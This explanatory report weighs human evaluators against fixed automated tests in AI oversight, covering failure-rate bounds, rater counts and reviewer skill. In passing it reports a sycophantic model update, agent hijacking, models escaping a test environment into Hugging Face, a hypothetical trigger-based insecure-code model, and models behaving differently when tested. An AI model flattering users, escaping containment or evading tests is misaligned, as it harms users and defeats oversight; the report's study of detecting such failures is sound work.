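# How many qualified human evaluators AI oversight requires, and whether certified fixed tests can replace them

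## What are human evaluators and fixed tests each used for?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the work people do to find out whether AI systems behave as they should, and to step in when they do not. A developer or regulator can do much of this work either by paying people to examine AI systems for as long as new ones appear, or by paying once for a test and rerunning it on each new model for little more than the price of the computing time. People who know enough to judge a virology answer or a security flaw are scarce and expensive. But a test is designed for particular models and dangers, which change over time.

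In a 2024 report on AI accountability, the US telecommunications agency NTIA found that the supply of capable evaluators lagged behind the pace of AI innovation. It also said that strict independence rules could leave too few qualified auditors, while looser rules would bring in more auditors but might weaken the audits. Demand has grown since. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a document at the White House pledging to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

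### Raters, assessors and fixed tests

An evaluator is anyone who judges AI outputs or systems as part of oversight. Some evaluators are raters, who grade individual outputs or transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did in one session). For example, a pharmacist is a rater when a developer pays them to say which of two chatbot answers about a drug dose is safer. Other evaluators are assessors, who examine a whole system or developer and usually come from an outside organisation. Since autumn 2026, some assessors, called embedded assessors, have had agreements to work inside a developer with access to its models, records and staff. The blogger thezvi describes one such team in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research who are due to spend four months at OpenAI.

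A fixed test is a set of tasks and scoring rules written in advance and reused without change. A published fixed test is a benchmark, such as GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has analysed the scores of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond and two other benchmarks. Test authors can also withhold the questions. NIST runs a programme that uses test data models cannot have seen beforehand, as PYMNTS reports in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

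A computer usually marks the answers to a fixed test, either against a key or with a second model as the judge. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for outside assessors, draws on the work of ten members, including the European Union. It says that automated marking is consistent and works at scale, but warns that evaluators who choose it tend to design tests around what a machine can mark, and may end up measuring a convenient stand-in for the thing they care about.

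People are still needed to score a test after its tasks are fixed. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on the same standard suite of software tasks it had used for earlier models. It found that the result depended heavily on its staff's judgement in detecting and treating certain runs.

### Four jobs that go by the name of oversight

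Developers first use human judgement during training, when raters score or rank a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of what scored well. A fixed test can do this grading by itself when answers can be checked against a key, as in arithmetic, or when a program must pass set checks. For other tasks, a fixed test mostly shows whether the model got better or worse on the test's questions after an update. Similarly, in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for supervising a model step by step comes mainly from mathematics and code, and open-ended work by agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision) often lacks steps with answers that anyone can verify.

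A single wrong grade has almost no effect, but training spreads a consistent grading mistake into every later conversation. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it because it flattered users. OpenAI had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to the company's explanation, which Futurism quotes in *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the main signal that had limited the flattery.

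The same episode is also relevant to testing before release, when evaluators check a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour and the developer can still hold it back. OpenAI later wrote that its offline evaluations of the update had generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. It had no specific test for sycophancy, the technical name for this flattery. Some of its expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released the update anyway.

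That supports using human testers, though less strongly than it first appears. The testers did not name the fault, and some of them were more concerned about a change of tone and style. Supporters of fixed tests can fairly argue that the company lacked one test and could have written it, but someone first has to notice what to test for.

For more dangerous abilities, developers ask specialists for more than a general impression. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how a panel of experts tried their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that answers any request, including harmful ones. They then scored how far its guidance would take a novice compared with an expert like themselves. A fixed test in the same field puts identical questions to every model, so a developer can compare new models with older ones. This is harder with a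 panel that invents its own scenarios. An error at this stage can expose the public to a danger that was missed or delay a useful model because of a false alarm.

Assessing a developer's safeguards means examining the company's precautions: the filters on its products, the systems that monitor its models, and the rules its staff follow. Apollo's team is to assess four claims about OpenAI, as thezvi lists them:

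- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions;
- strong tests and deliberate provocation do not bring such subversion out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

A fixed test can contribute to the second and the fourth by replaying a set of known provocations and counting how many produce subversion, or how many times a monitor raises the alarm. The third is a claim about what happened inside a company, so checking it requires somebody with access to go through records and talk to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of OpenAI's four assessor organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, as Boise State Public Radio reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry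 it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that assessors may ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Another of the four, Transluce, has people checking OpenAI's own alignment tests to find what they miss, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Safeguards also face attacks that nobody has listed yet. In 2025 a team from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body within NIST, found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and got past the product's protections in about half of its attempts, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI can now include that attack in a fixed test, but only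 because the team invented it first. When testing misses an attack like this, the company and everyone else keep relying on a protection that does not work. Outsiders may be harmed as well, as in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

The last job is to review a system's decisions once it is in service. For example, a loan officer confirms or overturns a model's refusals, or an engineer approves or rejects the code an agent has written. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats this oversight as a safety layer within broader risk management, and includes the handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. A fixed test cannot review new decisions as they arise, but it can measure in advance how often the system errs on similar cases,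 which helps the operator decide how much human review to arrange. *READY or Not* (2026) builds on this idea by reporting the reliability, supervision burden and running cost of a particular pairing of people and AI, rather than certifying the agent alone.

The harm from a missed error in use varies more than in the other jobs. A wrongly refused loan harms one applicant, who may be able to appeal. In AI development the damage can spread, because a flaw in AI-written research code may get into the next model, and the developer may then have to retrain that model to remove the flaw. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) makes this argument and adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI already writes 75% or more of their new code. It argues that the volume of output will overwhelm reviewers long before AI produces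 work that experts cannot understand, and that approval without understanding is worthless. More reviewers would not necessarily fix this. *READY or Not* cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and it names excessive trust in the machine as a central way human review fails.

Scalable oversight methods are meant to help people supervise AI work that is too large or too difficult for them to check unaided. Bodkin and colleagues quote a definition for each of these problems. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focused on making good use of limited human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) focused on supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses the second problem with a method for questions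 that no single expert can answer. Each expert only rules out an answer that their own field shows to be wrong, much as a heart specialist might say that a patient's illness is not cardiac without knowing what it is. The method uses many such partial verdicts to estimate how often an AI system is right, without a complete answer key. Other methods have models argue or criticise in front of a human judge.

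### Validation, certification and accreditation

Validating a test means gathering evidence that its scores mean what people take them to mean. Suppose a laboratory writes 200 questions about handling dangerous viruses to learn whether a chatbot could help an amateur do harm. It might check whether working virologists outscore students. This bears on construct validity, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes as whether an evaluation measures the concept it purports to measure. The laboratory might also check whether amateurs with a high-scoring chatbot do better at a harmless laboratory task than amateurs without one. This bears on external validity, which is whether the results carry over to real conditions. If the amateurs with the chatbot do no better, the questions may test textbook knowledge well but be a poor guide to whether a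 chatbot could help an amateur do harm.

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product, process or person meets a stated standard. The international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines it as a kind of "third-party attestation", meaning that the body is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for the management of AI. Bodkin and colleagues point out that an audit under that standard checks whether certain management processes exist, not what the staff understand. Such a certificate also provides no evidence about whether the 200 virus questions are any good.

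ISO/IEC reserve the word "accreditation" for a formal demonstration that an organisation that tests, audits or certifies is competent, impartial and consistent. People also speak of accrediting an expert, but a statement that a particular virologist has the skill to judge a chatbot's answers would be certification of a person in this vocabulary. The older ISO wording quoted in IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) lists persons alongside products, processes and systems. Vouching for the virologist is separate from validating the questions or certifying the chatbot, so a certified expert may use a test that nobody has validated, and a chatbot may be refused a certificate because it failed a well-validated test.

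The terms are not yet settled in AI. ISO/IEC use "validation" to mean confirming that a claim or product is plausible for an intended use, which overlaps with its meaning in testing but is not identical. NIST was still asking for comments in August 2026, in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), on how to define AI testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

### Why "how many evaluators?" has no single answer

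For raters and reviewers the arithmetic is simple. The number of people needed is

N = V × f × k × t / h

where V is the number of outputs a day, f the share of them that people review, k the number of separate judgements on each reviewed output, t the minutes per judgement and h the minutes a person can spend reviewing in a day.

In an invented example, a system makes 100,000 decisions a day, and 1% of them are wrong. Each reviewer works six hours a day, takes three minutes per decision, and spots 80% of the wrong decisions they see. If the operator only wants to know roughly how often the system errs, it can check a 1% sample with one reviewer per decision. That takes nine people, or more if the estimate has to be precise. They will see about ten of the day's 1,000 wrong decisions and catch about eight, so about 992 will go through.

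Now suppose the operator wants to stop wrong decisions and will tolerate at most 50 a day. Assigning one reviewer to every decision takes 834 people and lets 200 wrong decisions through. Assigning two takes 1,667 people and lets 40 through, provided the second reviewer does not tend to miss the same cases as the first. If the operator could find reviewers who spot 95% of wrong decisions, one per decision would be enough to meet the limit, again with 834 people. The number of people needed therefore ranges from nine to 1,667 for the same system and workload, depending on the job, the failure rate the operator accepts and the quality of each judgement. Ten times the volume would multiply all these figures by ten.

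The formula does not fit assessors, because their unit of work is a claim about a system or a company, and the effort depends on access and calendar time. NPR reports that before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, agreed to five business days for its evaluation but received four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio cut the scope of its work, and more staff might not have made up for the missing days.

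### Two views of what people are for

One view is that a standing pool of human evaluators is indispensable, because models change with every release and fail in new ways, and a fault that no test covers will be found only if someone is looking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds a more fundamental reason, which it calls a dependency trap. People most want help from AI where expert human judgement is unreliable or scarce, but they need human judgement to be confident that the help is sound.

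The opposing view is that people are needed mainly to build and validate tests. Once experts have put their judgement into tasks and scoring rules, a machine can apply these to any number of models to the same standard, and the experts need to return only to check and repair the tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective but are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, which would include an assessor with four days. The International Network's guide supports much of this view but still recommends that evaluators check automated scores against human judgements and keep up periodic human review. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often experts need to return, and whether enough of them will be available if nobody has employed them in the meantime.

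## How many human judgements does a reliable verdict take?

How often experts have to return matters less if each visit is short, and the length of a visit depends on the claim they want to support. Suppose they want to claim that a system fails in fewer than one case in a thousand. They can judge cases drawn at random from the system's work, and a short calculation gives the number they must judge without finding a failure.

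### Bounding a failure rate

Let p be the probability that the system fails on any one case, and assume that the cases are independent of each other. The chance that a single case is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n cases are all clean is (1 − p)^n. A system with a failure rate of 1% would get through 100 cases without a failure 37% of the time, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the one for which

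(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small p the solution is close to

p = 3 / n

This is the 95% upper bound, often called the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind to Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. Medical researchers use them for complications that have not happened yet, because a trial with no complications does not show that the risk is zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits this point to Eypasch and colleagues.

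Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the bound to AI safety tests. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 cases without a failure, 0.1% takes 2,995 and 0.01% takes 29,956. The 3/n approximation is quite accurate even for small samples. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false alarms among 20 test components and gives an upper limit of 13.9% for the false-alarm rate, compared with 15% from 3/n.

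The formula does not include the number of decisions the system makes. As long as the sample is a small fraction of those decisions, 3,000 random cases support the same bound for a system that makes 100,000 decisions a month as for one that makes 100,000 a day. A small team can therefore establish such a bound for a very large system.

But 3,000 is a minimum, because even a good system may fail once or twice in the sample. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, gets through the required run of clean cases only about 22% of the time. With a limit of 0.1%, a plan that allows for one failure needs about 4,740 cases, and one that allows for two needs about 6,300.

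### From cases to staff

At ten minutes each, 3,000 cases take 500 hours. That assumes reviewers notice every failure in front of them. If they miss half, the failures they see occur at only half the true rate. To show that the true rate is below 0.1%, they must show that the rate they see is below 0.05%, which takes 6,000 cases and 1,000 hours. In general,

cases needed = 3 / (s × p)

where s is the share of failures that reviewers spot and p is the rate they want to rule out.

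A developer that repeats this exercise for twelve releases a year needs 12,000 hours of review. If a full-time reviewer can spend 1,500 hours a year on judging, after holidays, training and meetings, the developer needs eight reviewers. Four would be enough if they missed no failures. If the limit were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, and reviewers still missed half of all failures, the developer would need 80.

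For bounding a failure rate, judging a fresh case is a better use of a reviewer's time than judging an old one again, provided that fresh cases cost nothing to collect. Suppose two reviewers each catch half of all failures and do not tend to miss the same ones. One reviewer alone needs 6,000 cases, which takes 6,000 judgements. If both review every case, they catch 75% of failures and need only 4,000 cases, but that takes 8,000 judgements. Second reviews are useful for checking alarms. A reviewer who wrongly flags one clean case in 500 will raise about a dozen false alarms in 6,000 cases, and a colleague can check those in two hours.

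The developer also has to measure s, the reviewers' detection rate. One way is to plant failures in their queue and count how many they report. A hundred planted failures, or about 17 hours of reviewing, would measure a detection rate near 50% to within about ten percentage points. If the true rate were 40% rather than 50%, the developer would need 7,500 cases instead of 6,000.

### What counts as one case

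The bound holds only if the cases are independent and drawn from the use that people care about. Test authors often write a few templates and then vary the wording, so a model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others too. The usual correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each family of variants and ρ is the correlation between them. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A test of 3,000 prompts would then count as about 880 independent ones, and a run with no failures would support a bound of 0.34% rather than 0.1%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide.

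Running the same task many times has a similar problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares developers' published results. In one result, OpenAI counted repeated attempts at one task, while in another, Anthropic counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. A report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can go directly into the formula as n. A reported rate of 0% is even less useful if the developer does not give the number of cases. In a preliminary review of nine developer disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and cases.

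The sample also has to resemble real use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Finding no failures on such prompts does not bound the failure rate in ordinary conversations unless someone can show that the two rates are connected. The test prompts may still resemble what real attackers type, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to check this against.

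Within these limits, fixed tests do well on common faults. Seven of the eight test suites that Kaur examined have more than the 299 prompts needed to rule out a fault rate of 1%. The largest has 2,100 prompts, fewer than the 2,995 needed to rule out a rate of 0.1%.

### One rater per item or many?

So far each case has been either a failure or not. Raters also grade things that reasonable people disagree about, such as how offensive a comment is or how helpful an answer is. A developer then has to decide how many people should grade each item.

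Let N be the number of items and K the number of raters who grade each one. If J different people share the work equally, the variance of the average score (the square of its typical error) is roughly

I/N + R/(N × K) + L/J

I measures how much the items differ from each other, R is the random noise in a single rating, and L measures how much raters differ in leniency. Adding items reduces the error from item differences and from noise, while adding raters per item reduces only the noise. The error from leniency falls only when more people join the panel, so even 10,000 items won't correct the bias of a small fixed panel that happens to be lenient.

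For example, suppose that on a five-point scale the standard deviation is 1 for both the items and the noise, and 0.3 for leniency. If three people all grade the same 1,000 items, their average has a typical error of 0.18 points. If they grade 10,000 items instead, the error is still 0.17. If 30 people share the original 3,000 ratings, 100 each, it falls to 0.07. The developer pays for the same number of hours but has to find and train ten times as many people. A small permanent team can therefore work enough hours and still have too few people.

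Graders' leniency matters less when comparing two systems, because the same people can grade both, but comparisons usually need more cases. Kaur calculates that if one model fails 1% of the time and another fails half as often, a test needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing that a single model's failure rate is below 1% takes 299 prompts.

When the total number of ratings is fixed and the developer wants an average score, the formula implies that one rater per item is best. Extra raters on an item leave fewer items, and they do not reduce the total noise because N × K stays the same. More raters per item are useful when a developer wants to know how closely a model matches human opinion on each item. Suppose people would give a comment 2.0 on average, model A predicts 2.0 and model B predicts 2.2. If four people rate the comment and their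 ratings have a standard deviation of 1, their average could easily be off by 0.5, which is more than the difference between the models. With 100 raters, the typical error is 0.1. Adding more comments with four ratings each would help, but each comparison would still be very noisy.

### What the simulations recommend

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated this choice. They fitted statistical models to real ratings, including toxicity ratings of 107,620 social media comments and offensiveness ratings of about 3,000 tweets. They then generated ratings for an ideal model and a slightly worse one, and checked how reliably a test could tell the two models apart with different values of N and K.

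For many common measures, 5 to 10 ratings per item were not enough. With a fixed budget, using up to 100 raters per item could make the test more sensitive for mean absolute error (the average distance between the model's score and the human average) and for a measure that compares the whole spread of ratings. A measure that only counts the items on which one model beats the other did better with more items and fewer raters. Even with 1,000 items, mean absolute error needed at least 25 raters per item to show a significant difference. Those 25,000 ratings would take about 420 hours at one minute each, or nearly three people working for a year at ten minutes each.

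The figure of 100 raters should be read with some caution. Both collections contain only five ratings per item, so Homan and colleagues had to assume how a hundred people's ratings would vary. They also treated ratings of different items as unrelated, although the same person usually rates many items.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dealt with much of this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real ratings and following individual raters from item to item. In one of their datasets, DICES, the same 123 people judged the safety of all 350 chatbot conversations. In the toxicity data, the same raters judged batches of 20 comments. The team also used D3code, which has 4,554 items that people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness. They made one simulated model worse by altering 30% of its responses at random, then looked for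 the smallest budget needed to detect the difference.

The table gives that budget and the number of raters per item that worked best with it. Accuracy here means how often the model's most common answer matches the raters'.

| Dataset and measure | Ignoring who gave each rating | Following raters across items |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 ratings, 40 per item | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item |
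| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 ratings, 9 per item | 1,000 ratings, 20 per item |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 ratings, 1 per item | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item |

Ignoring who gave each rating made the results look more certain than they were. If a harsh rater judges 350 conversations, an analysis that ignores the rater's identity treats one habit as 350 separate pieces of evidence. Smaller differences between models were also much harder to find. With only 20% of the responses altered and the DICES raters tracked across items, accuracy did not reveal the difference even with 50,000 ratings, while mean absolute error needed 2,500 ratings to reveal it.

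A budget of 1,000 ratings with 100 raters per conversation covers only ten conversations. That may be enough to show that one model matches human opinion better than another, but it is a poor way to look for faults. A fault that affects 1% of conversations would be missing from a random sample of ten about 90% of the time.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google, 2024) gives the opposite advice for studies that use professional translators as raters. The researchers collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations from English into German and Chinese, with three translators marking the errors in each text. They then simulated smaller studies from these ratings and measured how often a repeat study put the translation systems in a consistent order. One rater per text gave more stable rankings than two raters on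 half as many texts. Having the same person judge every system's translation of a given text helped even more, roughly doubling stability for German compared with assigning translations freely.

Riley and colleagues had at most three ratings per text, and they warn that the advice may not carry over to people without training. They cite an earlier study in which crowd workers scored translations directly, which recommended at least 15 ratings per item. Dorner and Hardt's work on choosing the better of two models agrees with the translation results. According to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), they found that, under certain assumptions, labelling new items can be better than relabelling old ones when the budget is large enough.

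These results are compatible because they apply to different situations. Many raters per item are worth paying for when people legitimately disagree and the developer wants to know how well a model reflects that disagreement. If trained raters share a standard and only have to rank systems or find faults, the money is usually better spent on more items. A developer can also vary the number of raters per item within one study. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more people to items that are likely to split opinion and fewer to items on which nearly everyone agrees. Its models predicted the amount of disagreement from the items alone, but only moderately well.

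### A budget of 576 hours

In *Qistas*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) budget the human rating for a planned study of how up to twelve language models treat Iraq's regional and religious groups. Raters will judge every answer in the part about the wording models use for historical events, and samples from two other parts, in which models receive pairs of requests that differ only in the group they mention. Each model receives each item six times, which gives 600 answers per model to judge, or 7,200 for twelve models. Two raters judge each answer, so the study needs 14,400 judgements, which would take 576 hours at 25 judgements an hour.

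That is less than 40% of one person's working year. The authors calculate that asking for the wording answers four times instead of six would cut the total to about 490 hours. Also using a smaller check of one of the paired tests would reduce it to 432, and testing ten models instead of twelve would reduce it further to 360. They intend to set the budget first and then fit the size of the test to it. They have not run any models yet, so the 25 judgements an hour is still an estimate.

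The budget is small partly because each judgement takes only 2.4 minutes, and partly because the claims are modest. The 600 answers per model come from 100 different items. If they were used to bound a failure rate, with each item counted as one case, a perfect result would rule out only rates above about 3%. The study has a different purpose, but its test for unequal refusals, which uses 50 pairs of requests, can also detect only large effects. If a model refuses exactly one request in each of 15 pairs, the test has a good chance of detecting bias only when at least about 84% of those refusals fall on the same side.

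### Rare and hidden failures

Random sampling becomes impractical when failures are rare enough. At ten minutes a case, ruling out a failure rate of 0.01% takes about 5,000 hours of review per release, even if reviewers miss nothing. Some of the most serious failures may be rarer still, and nobody has good estimates of how often they occur.

A larger sample may not help if a failure is deliberately hidden. For example, a model might write insecure code only when a prompt mentions a particular client. If no prompt in the sample mentions that client, the measured failure rate will be zero whether the sample has 300 cases or 3,000. Attackers cause a related problem because they do not choose requests at random. Once they find one that works, they repeat it. A sample of ordinary sessions would almost certainly have missed the US government team's attack on ChatGPT Agent.

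Reviewers can instead look where failures are more likely. Suppose a system fails in 0.1% of cases, and a monitor flags 2% of its traffic that contains 90% of the failures. A thousand random cases would contain about one failure, while a thousand flagged cases would contain about 45. Reviewing flagged cases is a much better way to find faults and learn how they happen, but it does less to establish the overall rate, because reviewers haven't looked at the other 98% of the traffic. Unless they have good reason to trust the monitor, they still need about 3,000 random cases from the unflagged traffic to show that the overall rate is below 0.1%.

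Specialists can also try to cause the failure themselves. Kaur compares the evidence from such a campaign with the evidence from random prompts, using an invented example in which a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. Finding nothing is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one. Equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate was 0.05% rather than 0.1% would require roughly 4,400 random prompts without a failure. Judging the responses at ten minutes each would take 733 hours. A campaign that took one expert two weeks would use about a ninth of that time, although the expert would be harder to find and probably more expensive.

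To make this comparison, the specialists have to measure how often the campaign succeeds against a model they already know to be dangerous. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the success rate. The specialists also need to know how often the campaign succeeds against acceptable models. If it breaks 85% of acceptable models and 90% of dangerous ones, five failed campaigns are weaker evidence than one failed campaign in the original example. A hundred prompts from one expert count as a single trial, because each prompt builds on the last. Even a campaign with a good record may find nothing if the model recognises the test and behaves differently.

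### Would checking one interaction in 20 be enough?

*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) reports an encouraging result from a simulation in which most raters were unreliable. A learning program had to choose between five actions using scores from ten simulated raters. Two raters were honest, five approved of everything, and three told the truth in some situations and reversed it in others. Occasionally the program also received a check showing whether its action had really been good, and it used these checks to learn which raters to trust in which situations.

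The program did not learn whom to trust when fewer than about 1% of interactions were checked. Its performance improved steeply as the share checked rose to about 5%, then levelled off. Taking the median of the raters' scores did worse than a simple method that trusted everyone.

Ghasemi and Crowley also argue that no way of combining scores can replace the checks when most raters may be wrong. If two groups of raters disagree and either could be the honest one, we can't tell from the scores alone which to believe. The printed proof has a gap, because all the raters agree on average in one of its two imagined worlds, so the scores would be enough to tell the worlds apart. The conclusion still holds if the two groups can swap roles.

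The simulated checks were more reliable than real ones are likely to be, because nobody could tamper with them and the mix of raters never changed. A real check usually requires a qualified person to work out the right answer, and that person may be wrong. At three minutes per decision, checking 5% of the 100,000 daily decisions in the earlier example would take 42 people.

But a busy system might not need to check such a large share. In Ghasemi and Crowley's mathematical analysis, the average loss from trusting the wrong raters depends on the total number of checks, so a system with a hundred times the traffic could check a share a hundred times smaller and have about the same average loss. One of their experiments ran for 5,000 interactions. Checking 5% of those would take only 250 checks, which one person could do in about a week at ten minutes each. Real raters would probably need more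 checking, since their weak spots are likely to be harder to identify than those of the simulated raters and may shift when a new model makes new kinds of mistake.

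## Who counts as qualified, and when does adding people stop helping?

Most of these staffing estimates depend on the share of failures a reviewer spots. A developer needed eight reviewers if they missed half of all failures, but only four if they missed none. A reviewer's job title does not show what that share is. A professor of virology may know far more about viruses than a student and still pass a bad chatbot answer because it is fluently written, because it is the sixtieth answer they have reviewed that day, or because the file lacks the record that would have exposed the mistake.

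An evaluator is therefore qualified for a particular job under particular conditions. They need to know the subject and be skilled at finding faults in AI work, since models make mistakes that people rarely make. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI research agent that puts a safety test's purpose in its file name, which the model under test can read. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer may not think to look for it. Evaluators also need time, access to the evidence that would settle a case, and enough independence from the developer that they don't lose pay or a contract for reporting a fault. A shortage of any one of these can waste the others. SecureBio's specialists had the expertise they needed, but had to cut the scope of their work because they had four days instead of five.

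### Credentials and measured skill

Institutions usually choose evaluators by their credentials. Alam and Patel (2015) wrote in *Peer review*, an editorial in *BMC Medicine*, that the journal selects reviewers for their reputation and expertise, but acknowledged that nobody had tested whether this produces good reviewers. AI auditing has begun to develop its own credentials. In *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) warn that competing certificate programmes may lower their standards to offer cheaper and faster training. Employers usually can't tell from even a demanding certificate what share of faults its holder will find.

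Employers can measure that directly with cases whose answers they already know. They can plant mistakes, called seeded errors, in the reviewer's queue, or add calibration cases, which are real cases that a slower and more careful process has already settled. Both methods also need cases without errors, because otherwise a reviewer who flags everything would get a perfect score.

Suppose a reviewer judges 100 cases, 20 of which contain a planted error. The reviewer flags 18 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 clean cases, for a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. With so few planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%, so the test can identify a very poor reviewer but can't show which of two good reviewers is better.

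In one study, peer reviewers with the credentials that a leading medical journal looks for missed about two-thirds of the major errors. The *BMJ* asked 607 of its reviewers to assess three reports of clinical trials, after researchers had added nine major errors. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the reviewers found an average of 2.6. *Keep calm and carry on* gives averages of 2.58 to 3.0 for the three papers.

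Planted errors can also make reviewers look better than they are. People can only plant mistakes they have thought of, and real errors in AI work may be harder to see. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training a model for human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss. A reviewer who finds 90% of planted errors might find far fewer of the errors that remain after such training. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and acknowledges that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

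### How often experts are right, and how often they agree

The GPQA benchmark, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, is an older measure of how much subject knowledge matters. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% of its science questions correctly, or 74% if slips they recognised afterwards are excluded. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The question writers earned bonuses for questions that specialists could answer and outsiders could not, so the gap is probably wider than on ordinary questions.

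Much AI work has no answer key, so researchers measure how often experts agree. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians judged whether chatbot answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Most cases had two judges, and the judges disagreed on 22.5% of cases. HealthBench's developers used a different measure and found agreement of between 55% and 75%.

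Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians did not cause most of the disagreement. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Physicians who seemed to be judging within their own specialty did not agree more often, but this was a weak test because Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess people's specialties from the cases they graded.

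Missing information mattered more. When a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were more than twice as high. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. An employer may therefore get more consistent verdicts by giving physicians a fuller record than by replacing them. Most of the variation in disagreement had no identifiable cause, and missing information explained only about 3% of it, so the improvement would probably be modest.

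Agreement also depends heavily on the task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) collects studies in which physicians grading the same clinical answers agreed 95% of the time on one set of cases and 67% on another, which used a demanding 19-point scoring scheme. Buckley and colleagues also note that earlier studies typically used small panels, often from one institution or specialty, so it is unclear whether generalists, specialists or physicians from community hospitals would have given the same verdicts.

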